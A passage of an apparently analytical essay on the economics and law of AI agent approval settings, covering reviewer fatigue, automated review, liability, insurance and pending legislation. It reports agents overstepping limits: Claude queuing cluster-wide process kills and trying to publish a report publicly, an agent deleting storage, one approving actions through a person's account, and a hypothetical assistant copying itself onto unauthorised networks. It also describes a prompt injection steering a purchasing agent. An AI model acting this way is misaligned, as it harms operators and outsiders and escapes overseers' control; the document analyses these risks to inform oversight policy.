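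One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided "I'm not going to read anything". They tested the result, saw that it worked and shipped it. Another said having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

People are selective about which checks they skip. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70.1% said they watched the agent more closely when a task was important or risky. But a task that seems safe to the developer can still be risky for someone else. The interviewee's test showed that the program ran, but it probably wouldn't have shown whether the agent had sent customer data elsewhere in the process.

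These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and the 20.6% is 22 people. The survey is better evidence that time pressure affects reviewing than of how common skipped reviews are. It also doesn't show that firms benefit from skipped reviews. A developer who skips a check meets the deadline, but the employer bears most of the cost of an accident, so some of these choices may be bad for the firm as well as for outsiders.

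A permissive setting could speed up work considerably. Anthropic reports that among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode could easily be causing part of this difference. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests to review by morning, which wouldn't work if the agents had to wait for someone to answer permission prompts.

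But Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for differences between users and non-users of auto mode. Before August 2026 people had to turn auto mode on themselves, and someone who runs agents all day has more reason to do that and would produce more pull requests anyway. The change of default offers a better test, because in mid-August auto mode became the default on some plans while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If auto mode causes the increase, output should have risen more on those plans than among Enterprise customers.

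Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft that linked adopting programming agents to a lasting rise in merged pull requests, but it concerned the use of agents, not their approval modes. Another study they cite found that pull requests written with AI were merged faster and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. So some of the extra output may also come from less checking during review.

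### The firm's threshold and everyone's

A firm that counts only its own money pays for a check when

c < p × r × F

Here c is the cost of checking one action, p is the chance that the action would cause severe harm, r is the share of such actions that the reviewer catches, and F is the firm's own loss from one accident. If E is the loss to everyone else, the check is worth having for society as a whole when

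c < p × r × (F + E)

Economists call E an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. When the cost of a check lies between the two thresholds, the firm saves money by skipping it, but other people lose more than the firm saves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lamp shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Approving one takes 15 seconds of an employee's time, which costs 25 cents at $60 an hour. One action in 100,000 would publish the customer list, so without checks this would happen about once every ten months. Each leak would cost the shop $20,000 in lost business and repairs, and fraud would cost 4,800 customers $100 each, or $480,000 in total.

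The table compares three ways of checking every action. The last two catch rates come from Anthropic's measurements of testers late in a session and of auto mode.

| Reviewer | Monthly cost | Saves the shop | Saves everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person who catches 90% | $2,500 | $1,800 | $45,000 |
| A tired person who catches 5% | $2,500 | $100 | $2,500 |
| A second model that catches 89%, at 1 cent per action | $100 | $1,780 | $44,500 |

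Careful review costs the shop $700 a month more than it saves the shop, so the shop skips it, even though the shop and its customers together would be $42,500 a month better off with it. Review by a tired reviewer saves only slightly more than it costs, even when everyone's losses are included.

Automated review saves the shop far more than it costs, even counting only the shop's own losses. It still misses 11% of the dangerous actions, which leaves an expected loss of $5,500 a month, of which the shop bears only $220. If a careful person also checked every action and caught 90% of what the model missed, the total expected loss would fall by $4,950, but the shop's share would fall by only $198. That check would cost the shop $2,500, so the shop does without it.

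Even for society, this second check is worthwhile only if the person catches at least 45% of what the model misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 5% of the commands the model missed. The firm's indifference does the most harm where a good second check is available, such as a trained reviewer who can see what an action will cause.

These sums treat every action as a separate risk, but one mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads planted text on a seller's web page and ignores a rival's quotes. It places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The book adds this effect to the cost per action:

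T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here, a is the share of actions that run without review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. Reviewed actions do no harm in this formula. If errors don't spread, the firm should review everything when h exceeds c, the cost of reviewing one action, and review nothing otherwise. If errors do spread and h is below c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 100%.

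In the lamp shop, the firm's own expected harm is 20 cents per unreviewed action, and a review costs 25 cents. If β is 1.5, then by the formula the shop should leave only about 8% of actions unreviewed, even if it counts only its own harm. So a firm may wrongly think that a permissive setting pays because it has counted single mistakes and overlooked the ones that repeat. According to the book, nobody has yet estimated its parameters for real agents.

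The book also points out that some actions benefit outsiders, and a full account would subtract those benefits. When a prompt delays something useful to outsiders, such as a safety warning, society's version of the rule should include the harm from that delay in c.

### What limited assets do to liability

If the law made the shop pay for all the harm its agent caused, the customers' losses would become the shop's own and the two thresholds would be the same. This works only if the shop can pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone who can't pay in full treats any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to take care.

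Limited liability creates a similar limit for companies by design. Owners can normally lose only what they put in, so if a company causes more harm than its assets can cover, the victims are not fully compensated.

Suppose the lamp shop is liable for all harm and has assets of $100,000. An accident now costs it the full $100,000 instead of $20,000. Careful review saves it $9,000 a month, so review is cheaper than no review. Liability that covers only a fifth of the harm is enough to change the shop's decision.

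If the shop already has automated review, adding a careful human reviewer saves it only $990 a month. The shop would need assets of about $253,000 to justify spending $2,500 on the reviewer.

Now suppose the agent risks a much larger but much rarer accident. For example, each action might have a one in 10 million chance of publishing a faulty plug-in that thousands of other shops install, causing $50 million of harm. The expected loss to society is the same as before.

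| | $500,000 accident | $50 million accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected loss to everyone, per month | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average time between accidents | 10 months | 83 years |
| Careful review ($2,500) saves the shop | $9,000 | $90 |
| Automated review ($100) saves the shop | $8,900 | $89 |

For the larger accident, even automated review at a cent per action no longer pays for itself. The shop would probably use it anyway to catch everyday mistakes, and it might also catch the rare accident. But the shop has almost no reason to pay for anything that helps only against such accidents, such as a separate approval before it publishes software that other firms install.

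Experience won't correct this either. A shop that has an accident every ten months soon learns that its settings are too loose, but one that averages an accident every 83 years will almost certainly see none and may conclude that its settings are safe. A thousand such shops would have about 12 accidents a year, with total losses of $600 million.

Shavell's model covers care in general, including review. The socially best level of care, x, minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm. An injurer who always has to pay for the harm (strict liability), cares only about average outcomes and has assets y smaller than L instead minimises roughly x + p(x)y. Injurers with very low assets take no care, and they take more as their assets grow.

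The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if they took too little care. Proper care then removes the whole liability instead of just making an accident less likely, so even an injurer with assets below the possible harm may find it worthwhile. For agents, much would depend on what courts accept as proper care. If a court accepted an employee's click on "approve", a firm would have good reason to pay employees to approve actions even if this prevented almost no harm.

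Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The lamp shop likewise decides whether to give its agent the customer list. If access earns the shop an extra $3,000 a month and the shop's own expected loss is $2,000, it will go ahead, even though the total expected loss is $50,000.

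Firms that could cause more harm than their assets would cover have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys full cover for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes buys no cover when its assets are below the possible harm.

### How strong is this effect?

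*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews later work on the problem. Studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, find strong evidence that firms take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from more demand for cover, though other organisations funded the research. The studies support Shavell's mechanism but don't show how large the effect is for firms that run AI agents.

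Trout also discusses an objection from the economist T. Randolph Beard. A firm that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost the money it spent on care to the victims anyway, so care effectively costs it less. If a firm spends $2,500 on care and still has a 50% chance of going bankrupt, the care effectively costs it $1,250. If the chance is 1%, as it is each month in the lamp shop with careful review and full liability, the care costs $2,475. The discount is therefore close to zero for rare accidents, where limited assets most weaken the incentive to take care.

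Liability can also fail when the firm is able to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that firms selling legal help from AI often limit their liability by contract. Their customers may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and people who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer are badly placed to sue. Many of these firms are also young and have limited funds, so a customer who wins may still not be paid in full.

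In the invented example, the amount of enforcement needed to make careful review pay depends on the checks the shop already has. If the shop has ample assets and no other check, careful review pays once the shop expects to cover about 1.6% of its customers' losses. If it already has automated review, adding careful review pays only once it expects to cover about 48%. Weak liability can therefore get firms to adopt a basic check, but getting them to reduce the remaining risk takes much stronger liability.

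*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through their own legal entities, with limited liability. It argues that owners would not escape all liability, because existing legal doctrines already expose them in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm. If nobody could feasibly have prevented it, holding the owner responsible deters nothing, and limited liability encourages people to start useful businesses.

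The argument about deterrence is only partly right. A firm that couldn't have stopped a particular mistake could still have given the agent less access or not used it for that job, and liability influences those decisions too. The argument about encouraging business is stronger, because full liability would also discourage some firms from running agents that do far more good than harm. The paper acknowledges that experience may show owners should bear more liability.

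### A model of over-deployment

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that computing power is making it ever cheaper to have agents do work, while checking that work still takes scarce human time. The gap leaves a growing amount of work that agents can do and nobody can afford to check. In their model, the harmful part of this work is

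X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

Here L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share that someone checks, and τ measures how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. If agents take 10,000 actions, of which 1% go against what people wanted and 60% go unchecked, then X is 60.

Catalini and colleagues compare X with pollution. Unlike factory smoke, which is easy to tell apart from the factory's product, harmful agent work looks like useful work until it fails. Their example is code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. A firm can therefore report higher output while building up losses that appear later, possibly in somebody else's accounts.

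Each firm chooses a checking budget, B, to keep the sum of its checking costs, C(B), and its own liability as low as possible. Liability is ℓX, where ℓ is the amount the firm actually pays for each unit of harmful work. The firm increases its budget until the next dollar of checking saves it exactly one dollar of liability:

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L · s′(B)

Suppose raising the checked share from 40% to 90% costs $2,500 and cuts X from 60 to 10. If the firm pays $100 for each harmful action, the extra checks save it $5,000, so it does them. If it pays $5, the same checks would save only $250, less than they cost, so it skips them. Catalini and colleagues conclude that as ℓ approaches zero, checking budgets fall towards the lowest feasible level and firms deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents. They call this the central market failure of an economy run on agents.

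The direction of this result is convincing, because a firm that pays for less of the harm has less reason to check. The collapse in checking budgets is harder to accept, because the simplified equation that determines them leaves out revenue. In the paper's full profit equation, checking also raises the firm's useful output and so its revenue. With revenue included, a firm would do some checking even if it had no liability, as the lamp shop does when it adopts automated review to protect its own $20,000.

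They also assume that the cost of a check depends on human time, rising with wages and with the time it takes to learn whether an action was right, and falling with the reviewer's experience. This fits a medical or investment decision that may take years to prove wrong, but fits a shell command much less well, since a second model can judge the command before it runs. In August, Anthropic stopped charging customers on four of its plans for the extra computing its classifier uses.

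Catalini and colleagues consider having AI check AI and agree that it would be cheap. But they assume that agents would then drift from people's intentions much faster, because the agent and the checker share blind spots. They assume this extra drift only for AI checkers and don't estimate its size.

Models make some of the same errors, so an AI reviewer may miss an agent's mistakes. But busy people catch few dangerous commands, so human review shouldn't be treated as the reliable standard in every setting. The shared errors may still become important over time, especially if AI reviewers also help train later agents.

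The model also uses a single price for harm, although a firm with limited assets pays a smaller share of the harm in larger accidents. With $100,000 in assets, the lamp shop pays 20 cents per dollar of harm in a $500,000 accident, but a fifth of a cent per dollar in a $50 million one. Firms could therefore face reasonable liability on average and still pay for almost none of the harm in the largest accidents, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

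Catalini and colleagues also calculate when an additional agent does society more harm than good. Let v be the value of one more unit of agent work if someone checks it. Deployment stops being worthwhile when τ falls below

1 − v·s/(1 − s)

If v is 0.5 and people check half of the work, agents need to follow people's intentions only 50% of the time. If people check a fifth, the figure rises to 87.5%. But this formula treats all unchecked work as worthless, although a correct refund is worth the same to a customer whether or not someone reviewed it. It therefore puts the danger point too high wherever agents do most of their unchecked work well. It also counts every harmful unit as equally harmful, so it can't represent a rare disaster.

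Their core model takes wages and checking budgets as given. The section on over-deployment lets firms choose their budgets but doesn't derive how wages and prices would respond. If good reviewers became scarce, their pay would rise, and more people might train for the work. Higher pay would also make human checks more expensive in the meantime, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Catalini and colleagues don't test the model on data from firms. In the model, firms check more when they use more agents, because they have more at stake. The nearest evidence, a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, doesn't support this result. It found no significant link between the autonomy developers gave their agents and the safeguards they used. But the survey is only a weak test, because it measured autonomy rather than the number of agents and covered individuals rather than firms.

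### When the firm has enough reason of its own

The conflict disappears if the firm bears all the harm. If the lamp shop's agent could do only $20,000 of damage, all of it to the shop's own records, the shop would still skip careful review, and that would be the right choice from everyone's point of view. If the potential damage were $500,000 and the shop could afford to lose that much, it would pay for the review.

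A company that could lose a lot of its own work to an agent's commands has good reason to check them before they run, whatever happens to outsiders. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode, the default for Claude Code inside the company, flagged the commands before they ran.

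Cheap checks have a similar effect because they cost less than even the firm's own share of the harm. Checking all 10,000 actions by hand cost the lamp shop more than it saved, but a person can be a cheap check if the agent asks rarely. Suppose the shop has automated review and also sends a careful person the 200 actions a month that email a large group or export customer data. If those actions account for 80% of the remaining danger and the person catches 90% of it, the shop saves about $158 for $50 of work, and everyone together saves $3,960.

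Large assets help only if victims can make the firm pay. Trout notes that for firms with considerable assets, the inability to pay matters only in very large accidents. A big retailer could therefore pay for most of the harm its agent could do to its customers, but not for a failure that spreads across an industry. A large company can also put a risky activity in a subsidiary that owns little, so the size of the group doesn't always show how much it stands to lose.

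Repeat customers can punish a firm without going to court. If the leak also drove away 50 customers, each worth $200 in profit to the lamp shop, the shop's own loss would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. Careful review would then save the shop $2,700 a month, just enough to cover the cost of the review if the shop has no other check.

Customers can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Trout reports that in economic models, firms take less care than they should when buyers can't see how safe a product is. Reputation can partly make up for this, but less so when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. A lamp buyer can't see which approval mode the shop's agent runs in, and may never learn that the shop was the source of a leak.

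People who never deal with the firm have even less influence. A supplier that the agent falsely accuses can stop selling to the shop, but someone whose computer is infected by the shop's plug-in has no business with the shop to withdraw.

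## Who controls the settings, and what would make them tighter?

The vendor that picks the defaults and the operator's administrators have a say in an agent's settings. So do courts and legislators, who can make loose settings expensive, and any insurer that agrees to cover the risk. People harmed because of those settings, such as a customer whose address leaks or a stranger whose computer the agent infects, have no say in them.

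### The vendor's default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and firms that use Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to study the change. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations to the new default.

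The main argument for the change is that it replaces worse habits. In June, many users had allow rules that let almost any command run, and auto mode suspends those rules. But the change had less effect on bypass mode, where a quarter of interactive sessions started. Users who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic automatically moved only users who had never picked a mode, most of whom had been approving actions by hand.

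A vendor is also well placed to learn about rare accidents. A single lamp shop will probably never see its $50 million accident, but a vendor with thousands of similar customers would see some every year and could write a rule for all of them. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, which few small firms would have thought to write a rule against.

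The main argument against letting a vendor set the default is that one company's choice now sets the risk that many firms take, and the people most exposed to that risk aren't its customers. Its customers want speed, and Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic would lose sales after a widely reported accident, but not after a leak that nobody traces to an agent.

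Anthropic's published safety tests also covered only Claude Code. The October change extended automated review to apps that people presumably use more for emails and shared documents than for shell commands. A mistake in an email or shared document is more likely to reach someone outside the firm.

Another vendor's automated review may give different protection. In the prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs, no attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the tests, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had just updated Auto-review when the results came out. A firm that chose between the products on price would accept any difference in protection without considering it.

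Protective defaults do the most good in firms that never think about outsiders, because they work without the firm having to decide anything. But a vendor will make the defaults only as strict as it finds worthwhile.

### What administrators can lock

An administrator can send settings to every employee's copy of the agent software. In Claude Code, one of these settings determines the mode in which sessions start, and another removes auto mode. Because employees can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, an administrator who wants to rule out bypass mode has to disable it, not just choose a different default. Administrators can also add to auto mode's list of hard denials.

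The setting that looks strictest may not be the safest. If an administrator turns off auto mode because they don't think a model should make security decisions, employees go back to answering permission prompts, and they approve nearly all of them.

Garner Health, the healthcare technology company that made auto mode its default, connected Claude Code to its sales, support and business data. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do). Garner therefore uses fairly standard workflows and keeps those records.

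Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, routes its agents' requests to connected tools through a proxy, an intermediary service that inspects each request and restricts which tools the agents can use. This narrows the agents' permissions before auto mode evaluates anything.

About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a denial by auto mode, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. Needless blocks could produce the same figure. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 26 ordinary actions is

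1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Some of these customers were more careful when the agent dealt with other people. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro, goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. But a clumsy message also embarrasses the person who appears to have sent it, so these users had their own reasons to be careful. None of the limits Vorwerck describes protects only outsiders. Administrators work for the firm, so they have little reason to spend its money on a limit that protects only other people.

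### When employees work around strict rules

Before auto mode existed, Nuro considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission checks, but the engineers hated the prompts. Zhou started building a substitute that used a small model to approve the 90% of actions that were routine and send sensitive ones to a person. The design was sensible, but another frustrated employee might install an agent on a personal account, where the firm has no limits or logs.

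Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they give no figures.

Suppose a firm requires careful human review that stops 90% of dangerous actions, but a tenth of the work moves to unapproved tools with no checks. If that work is as risky as the rest, the firm stops only 81% of dangerous actions. Automated review that stops 89% would stop more if everybody used it. Human review would be the better choice only if no more than about 1% of the work escaped it.

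This favours controls that rarely interrupt people. A login that can't export the customer list interrupts no one until the agent tries to export it. Administrators still need a quick way to grant extra access for legitimate tasks, or employees will have the same reason to look for a way round the controls.

A firm can't safely assume that only the employee is responsible for unapproved use of AI agents. Drawing on company law in Australia, the UK and the US, Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must keep themselves informed and maintain systems that report serious risks, so they ought to know about harm from unapproved agents. If courts agree, boards will have a reason to find out which agents their staff use and to offer an approved one that staff are willing to use.

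### How a court might judge a skipped confirmation

Under negligence law, a person who takes too little care can be liable for the foreseeable harm that results. Blycha and colleagues argue that foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened. A firm that gave an agent access to its customer list could therefore foresee a leak, even if nobody could have predicted the command that caused it.

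Courts then weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger it addresses. In the lamp shop, a careful confirmation costs 25 cents and prevents an average of $4.50 of harm, but the shop would bear only 18 cents of that harm. A court would also count the customers' losses and could find that the shop was careless to skip the confirmation.

The customers would have more trouble proving that the missing confirmation caused their loss, because they would normally have to show that asking for one would probably have prevented the leak. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the shop could argue that a person would most likely have approved the command anyway.

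That defence works less well for a firm that switched off automated review, since auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and leaving it on has little downside. An over-broad credential would be hardest to defend. If PocketOS's agent had held a token that couldn't delete storage, its request would have failed whether or not anyone was paying attention.

If courts reason this way, lawsuits will push firms towards narrow credentials and automated review more than towards extra prompts.

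US law also makes a person or firm that acts through someone else liable for carelessness in selecting, supervising or controlling them. *How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 article by two law professors and a philosopher, cites this rule in its discussion of human employees. For software, the closest equivalent to supervision is choosing an approval mode and a credential, but a court would have to decide whether the two are comparable.

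### Would logs of the settings help?

An injured customer usually can't see which settings the firm used. A useful record would include dated copies of the settings, the account that changed them and what each credential allowed. It would also show whether a rule, a model or a person had approved each action, because an agent can approve things through a person's account, as one did at a fintech startup.

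Such a log could help a careful firm defend itself, but it could also help a customer prove a careless firm's fault, so careless firms have a reason not to keep one. *How to Count AIs* argues that everyone who builds or uses agents, even those who mean no harm, would prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace, because tracing can lead to liability. Only a fifth of the developers surveyed in August and September said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

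Lawmakers could require firms to keep logs, or let courts presume that missing logs would have hurt the firm's case if it should have kept them. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, along with software that checks the applicable legal rules before the agent acts. Ordinary logs would supply much of the evidence at far lower cost, at least when all the agents belong to one firm.

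### Operators' duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override or stop them and stay aware that they may rely on them too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's word for operators, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

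Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. An operator therefore needs to check which date now applies to its system.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't require a person to approve every action, which fits the evidence on reviewer fatigue. But an agent that handles refunds or edits a website will usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the lamp shop could run its agent in bypass mode without breaching either article.

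Liability rules could fill this gap, but the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who is part of a renewed push for such rules, about the gaps the withdrawal left. EU lawmakers were split in late October over whether to bring the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

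The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, mainly concerns manufacturers. Blycha and colleagues note that, under the directive, whether a product is defective depends partly on how people can be expected to use it. If a vendor knows that users approve almost everything, a court might ask whether a product that relies on their approval is safe enough.

### What if the developer had to pay?

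*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a proposed US law, the SAFE AI Act, would make the companies that build AI models liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the act on 19 November 2026. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

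The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, so it would not necessarily displace state rules that make operators pay.

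Suppose the lamp shop already uses automated review, and the law makes the developer pay for the customers' $480,000 in losses after a leak. If the customers would never have sued the shop, its decision doesn't change, because it still bears too little of the loss to hire a careful second reviewer. But if the shop had expected to pay more than about 48% of its customers' losses, it had a reason to hire the reviewer, and making the developer pay instead removes that reason.

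With automated review in place, leaks from the shop's agent would cost the developer an expected $5,280 a month, giving it a new reason to act. It could make the classifier stricter, charge more for looser modes, or remove the bypass mode. These changes would affect thousands of operators, including those that no customer would ever sue.

A developer doesn't control every setting, though. PocketOS ran an Anthropic model in Cursor's software with a Railway token. Anthropic might have trained the model to stop and ask, but it couldn't have limited what the token allowed. Developers and operators could also disagree about what "unintended" means. If an operator tells an agent to clean up old records and gives it an administrator's login, the developer will say that the operator authorised the deletion.

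A developer might try to make the operator repay the cost by contract. That would restore the operator's reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets, and a shop with $100,000 can't repay $480,000. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model state law that would void such contracts for frontier developers. It would also give victims six years to sue after they discover the injury, which would help people who learn of a leak late. But the law would cover only catastrophic harm, so the lamp shop's customers couldn't use it.

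The institute's other model law, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would instead authorise joint and several liability across the companies that build and supply an AI product. A victim could collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves. If the rule also covered operators, the lamp shop would still have its assets at stake, and the developer would pay what the shop couldn't. For harm to outsiders, this looks better than moving all the liability to the developer or the operator, although it would give developers a reason to refuse small, risky customers.

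Other US proposals differ on whether operators should be liable at all:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act, Representative Lori Trahan's plan to help outsiders bring lawsuits against the companies that develop AI.
- A federal draft that circulated in June would leave most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).
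- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to a summary on Mondaq.
- Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models that people misuse.

The third proposal would affect settings most directly, because the operator chooses the credential and the approval mode. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

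### When there is nobody useful to sue

Even a well-drafted law can fail if the victim can't find the responsible person or that person can't pay. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical home user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

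The article calls connecting an agent's actions to a person or firm "thin" identification, and compares it to the checks banks make on their customers' identities. Without it, a court can't ask who was careless. Even if the victim finds the right person, that person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

The article's deeper objection is that even a careful, solvent owner may be unable to prevent the harm. Agents make many decisions that no person reviews, and checking them all would cancel the benefit of using an agent. The article compares this to a murder by an employee. The employer should be liable if it ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it, but the law also needs to deter the employee.

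One proposal is to create incentives that work on AI systems directly. Agents would run companies called A-corps, owned by identifiable people. An agent would need a digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money for the company. Because the company could lose money in a lawsuit, the agent managing it would have a reason to choose its subordinate agents carefully and give them narrow permissions. In effect, the managing agent would take over much of the administrator's job.

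The A-corp proposal assumes that agents have stable goals and will protect the money they need to pursue them. If they don't, a lawsuit would take the company's money without making the agent more careful. An A-corp with few assets would also have little incentive to avoid harm it couldn't pay for, like any other company in that position. Tracing agents to their owners would be useful even without the rest of the proposal, especially when agents from several firms work together.

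The problem is less severe for an ordinary firm with one agent, because the operator can block access to the customer list without foreseeing every decision the agent will make. The article's argument is strongest where the agent needs broad access to do its job and many of its actions are hard to reverse.

### What an insurer could change

An insurer that pays for harm to customers has a reason, which the operator lacks, to care about the agent's settings. With automated review, the lamp shop's agent causes an expected $5,500 of harm a month, including the shop's own losses. A careful second reviewer cuts this to $550 and costs $2,500. If the insurer covers all the harm and passes on the saving, the shop's premium falls by $4,950, so the shop gains from a check that it would otherwise skip.

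As Shavell's model predicts, the shop has little reason to buy the policy. Even if the law makes it liable for everything, it can't lose more than its assets, so going uninsured costs it an expected $1,100 a month, far less than the $5,500 premium. A shop that customers never sue has even less reason to buy. Insurance would therefore tighten settings most where the law requires cover or a large customer insists on it.

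The insurer also has to know which settings the firm uses. An annual form is of little use if an employee can change modes by pressing two keys. The insurer could instead require a central lock on bypass mode, backups the agent can't delete, and logs the insurer can inspect. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless the firms had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

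Very large accidents are harder to insure. Insurers normally rely on most customers having no claim at any one time, but one flaw in a widely used classifier could lead thousands of firms to claim in the same week. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that some harms from frontier models would be too large for any single victim or operator to absorb or insure, and that developers should therefore be liable. An insurer could cap what it pays, but that would again leave outsiders exposed to the largest accidents.

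An insurer can discourage bypass mode by charging more for it or by refusing to pay whenever somebody has used it. Both give the shop a reason to avoid the mode, but customers stay covered under the higher premium, whereas under the refusal they lose their protection when an employee breaks the rule. If a leak then cost 4,800 customers $100 each, they could recover at most the shop's $100,000, or about $21 each.
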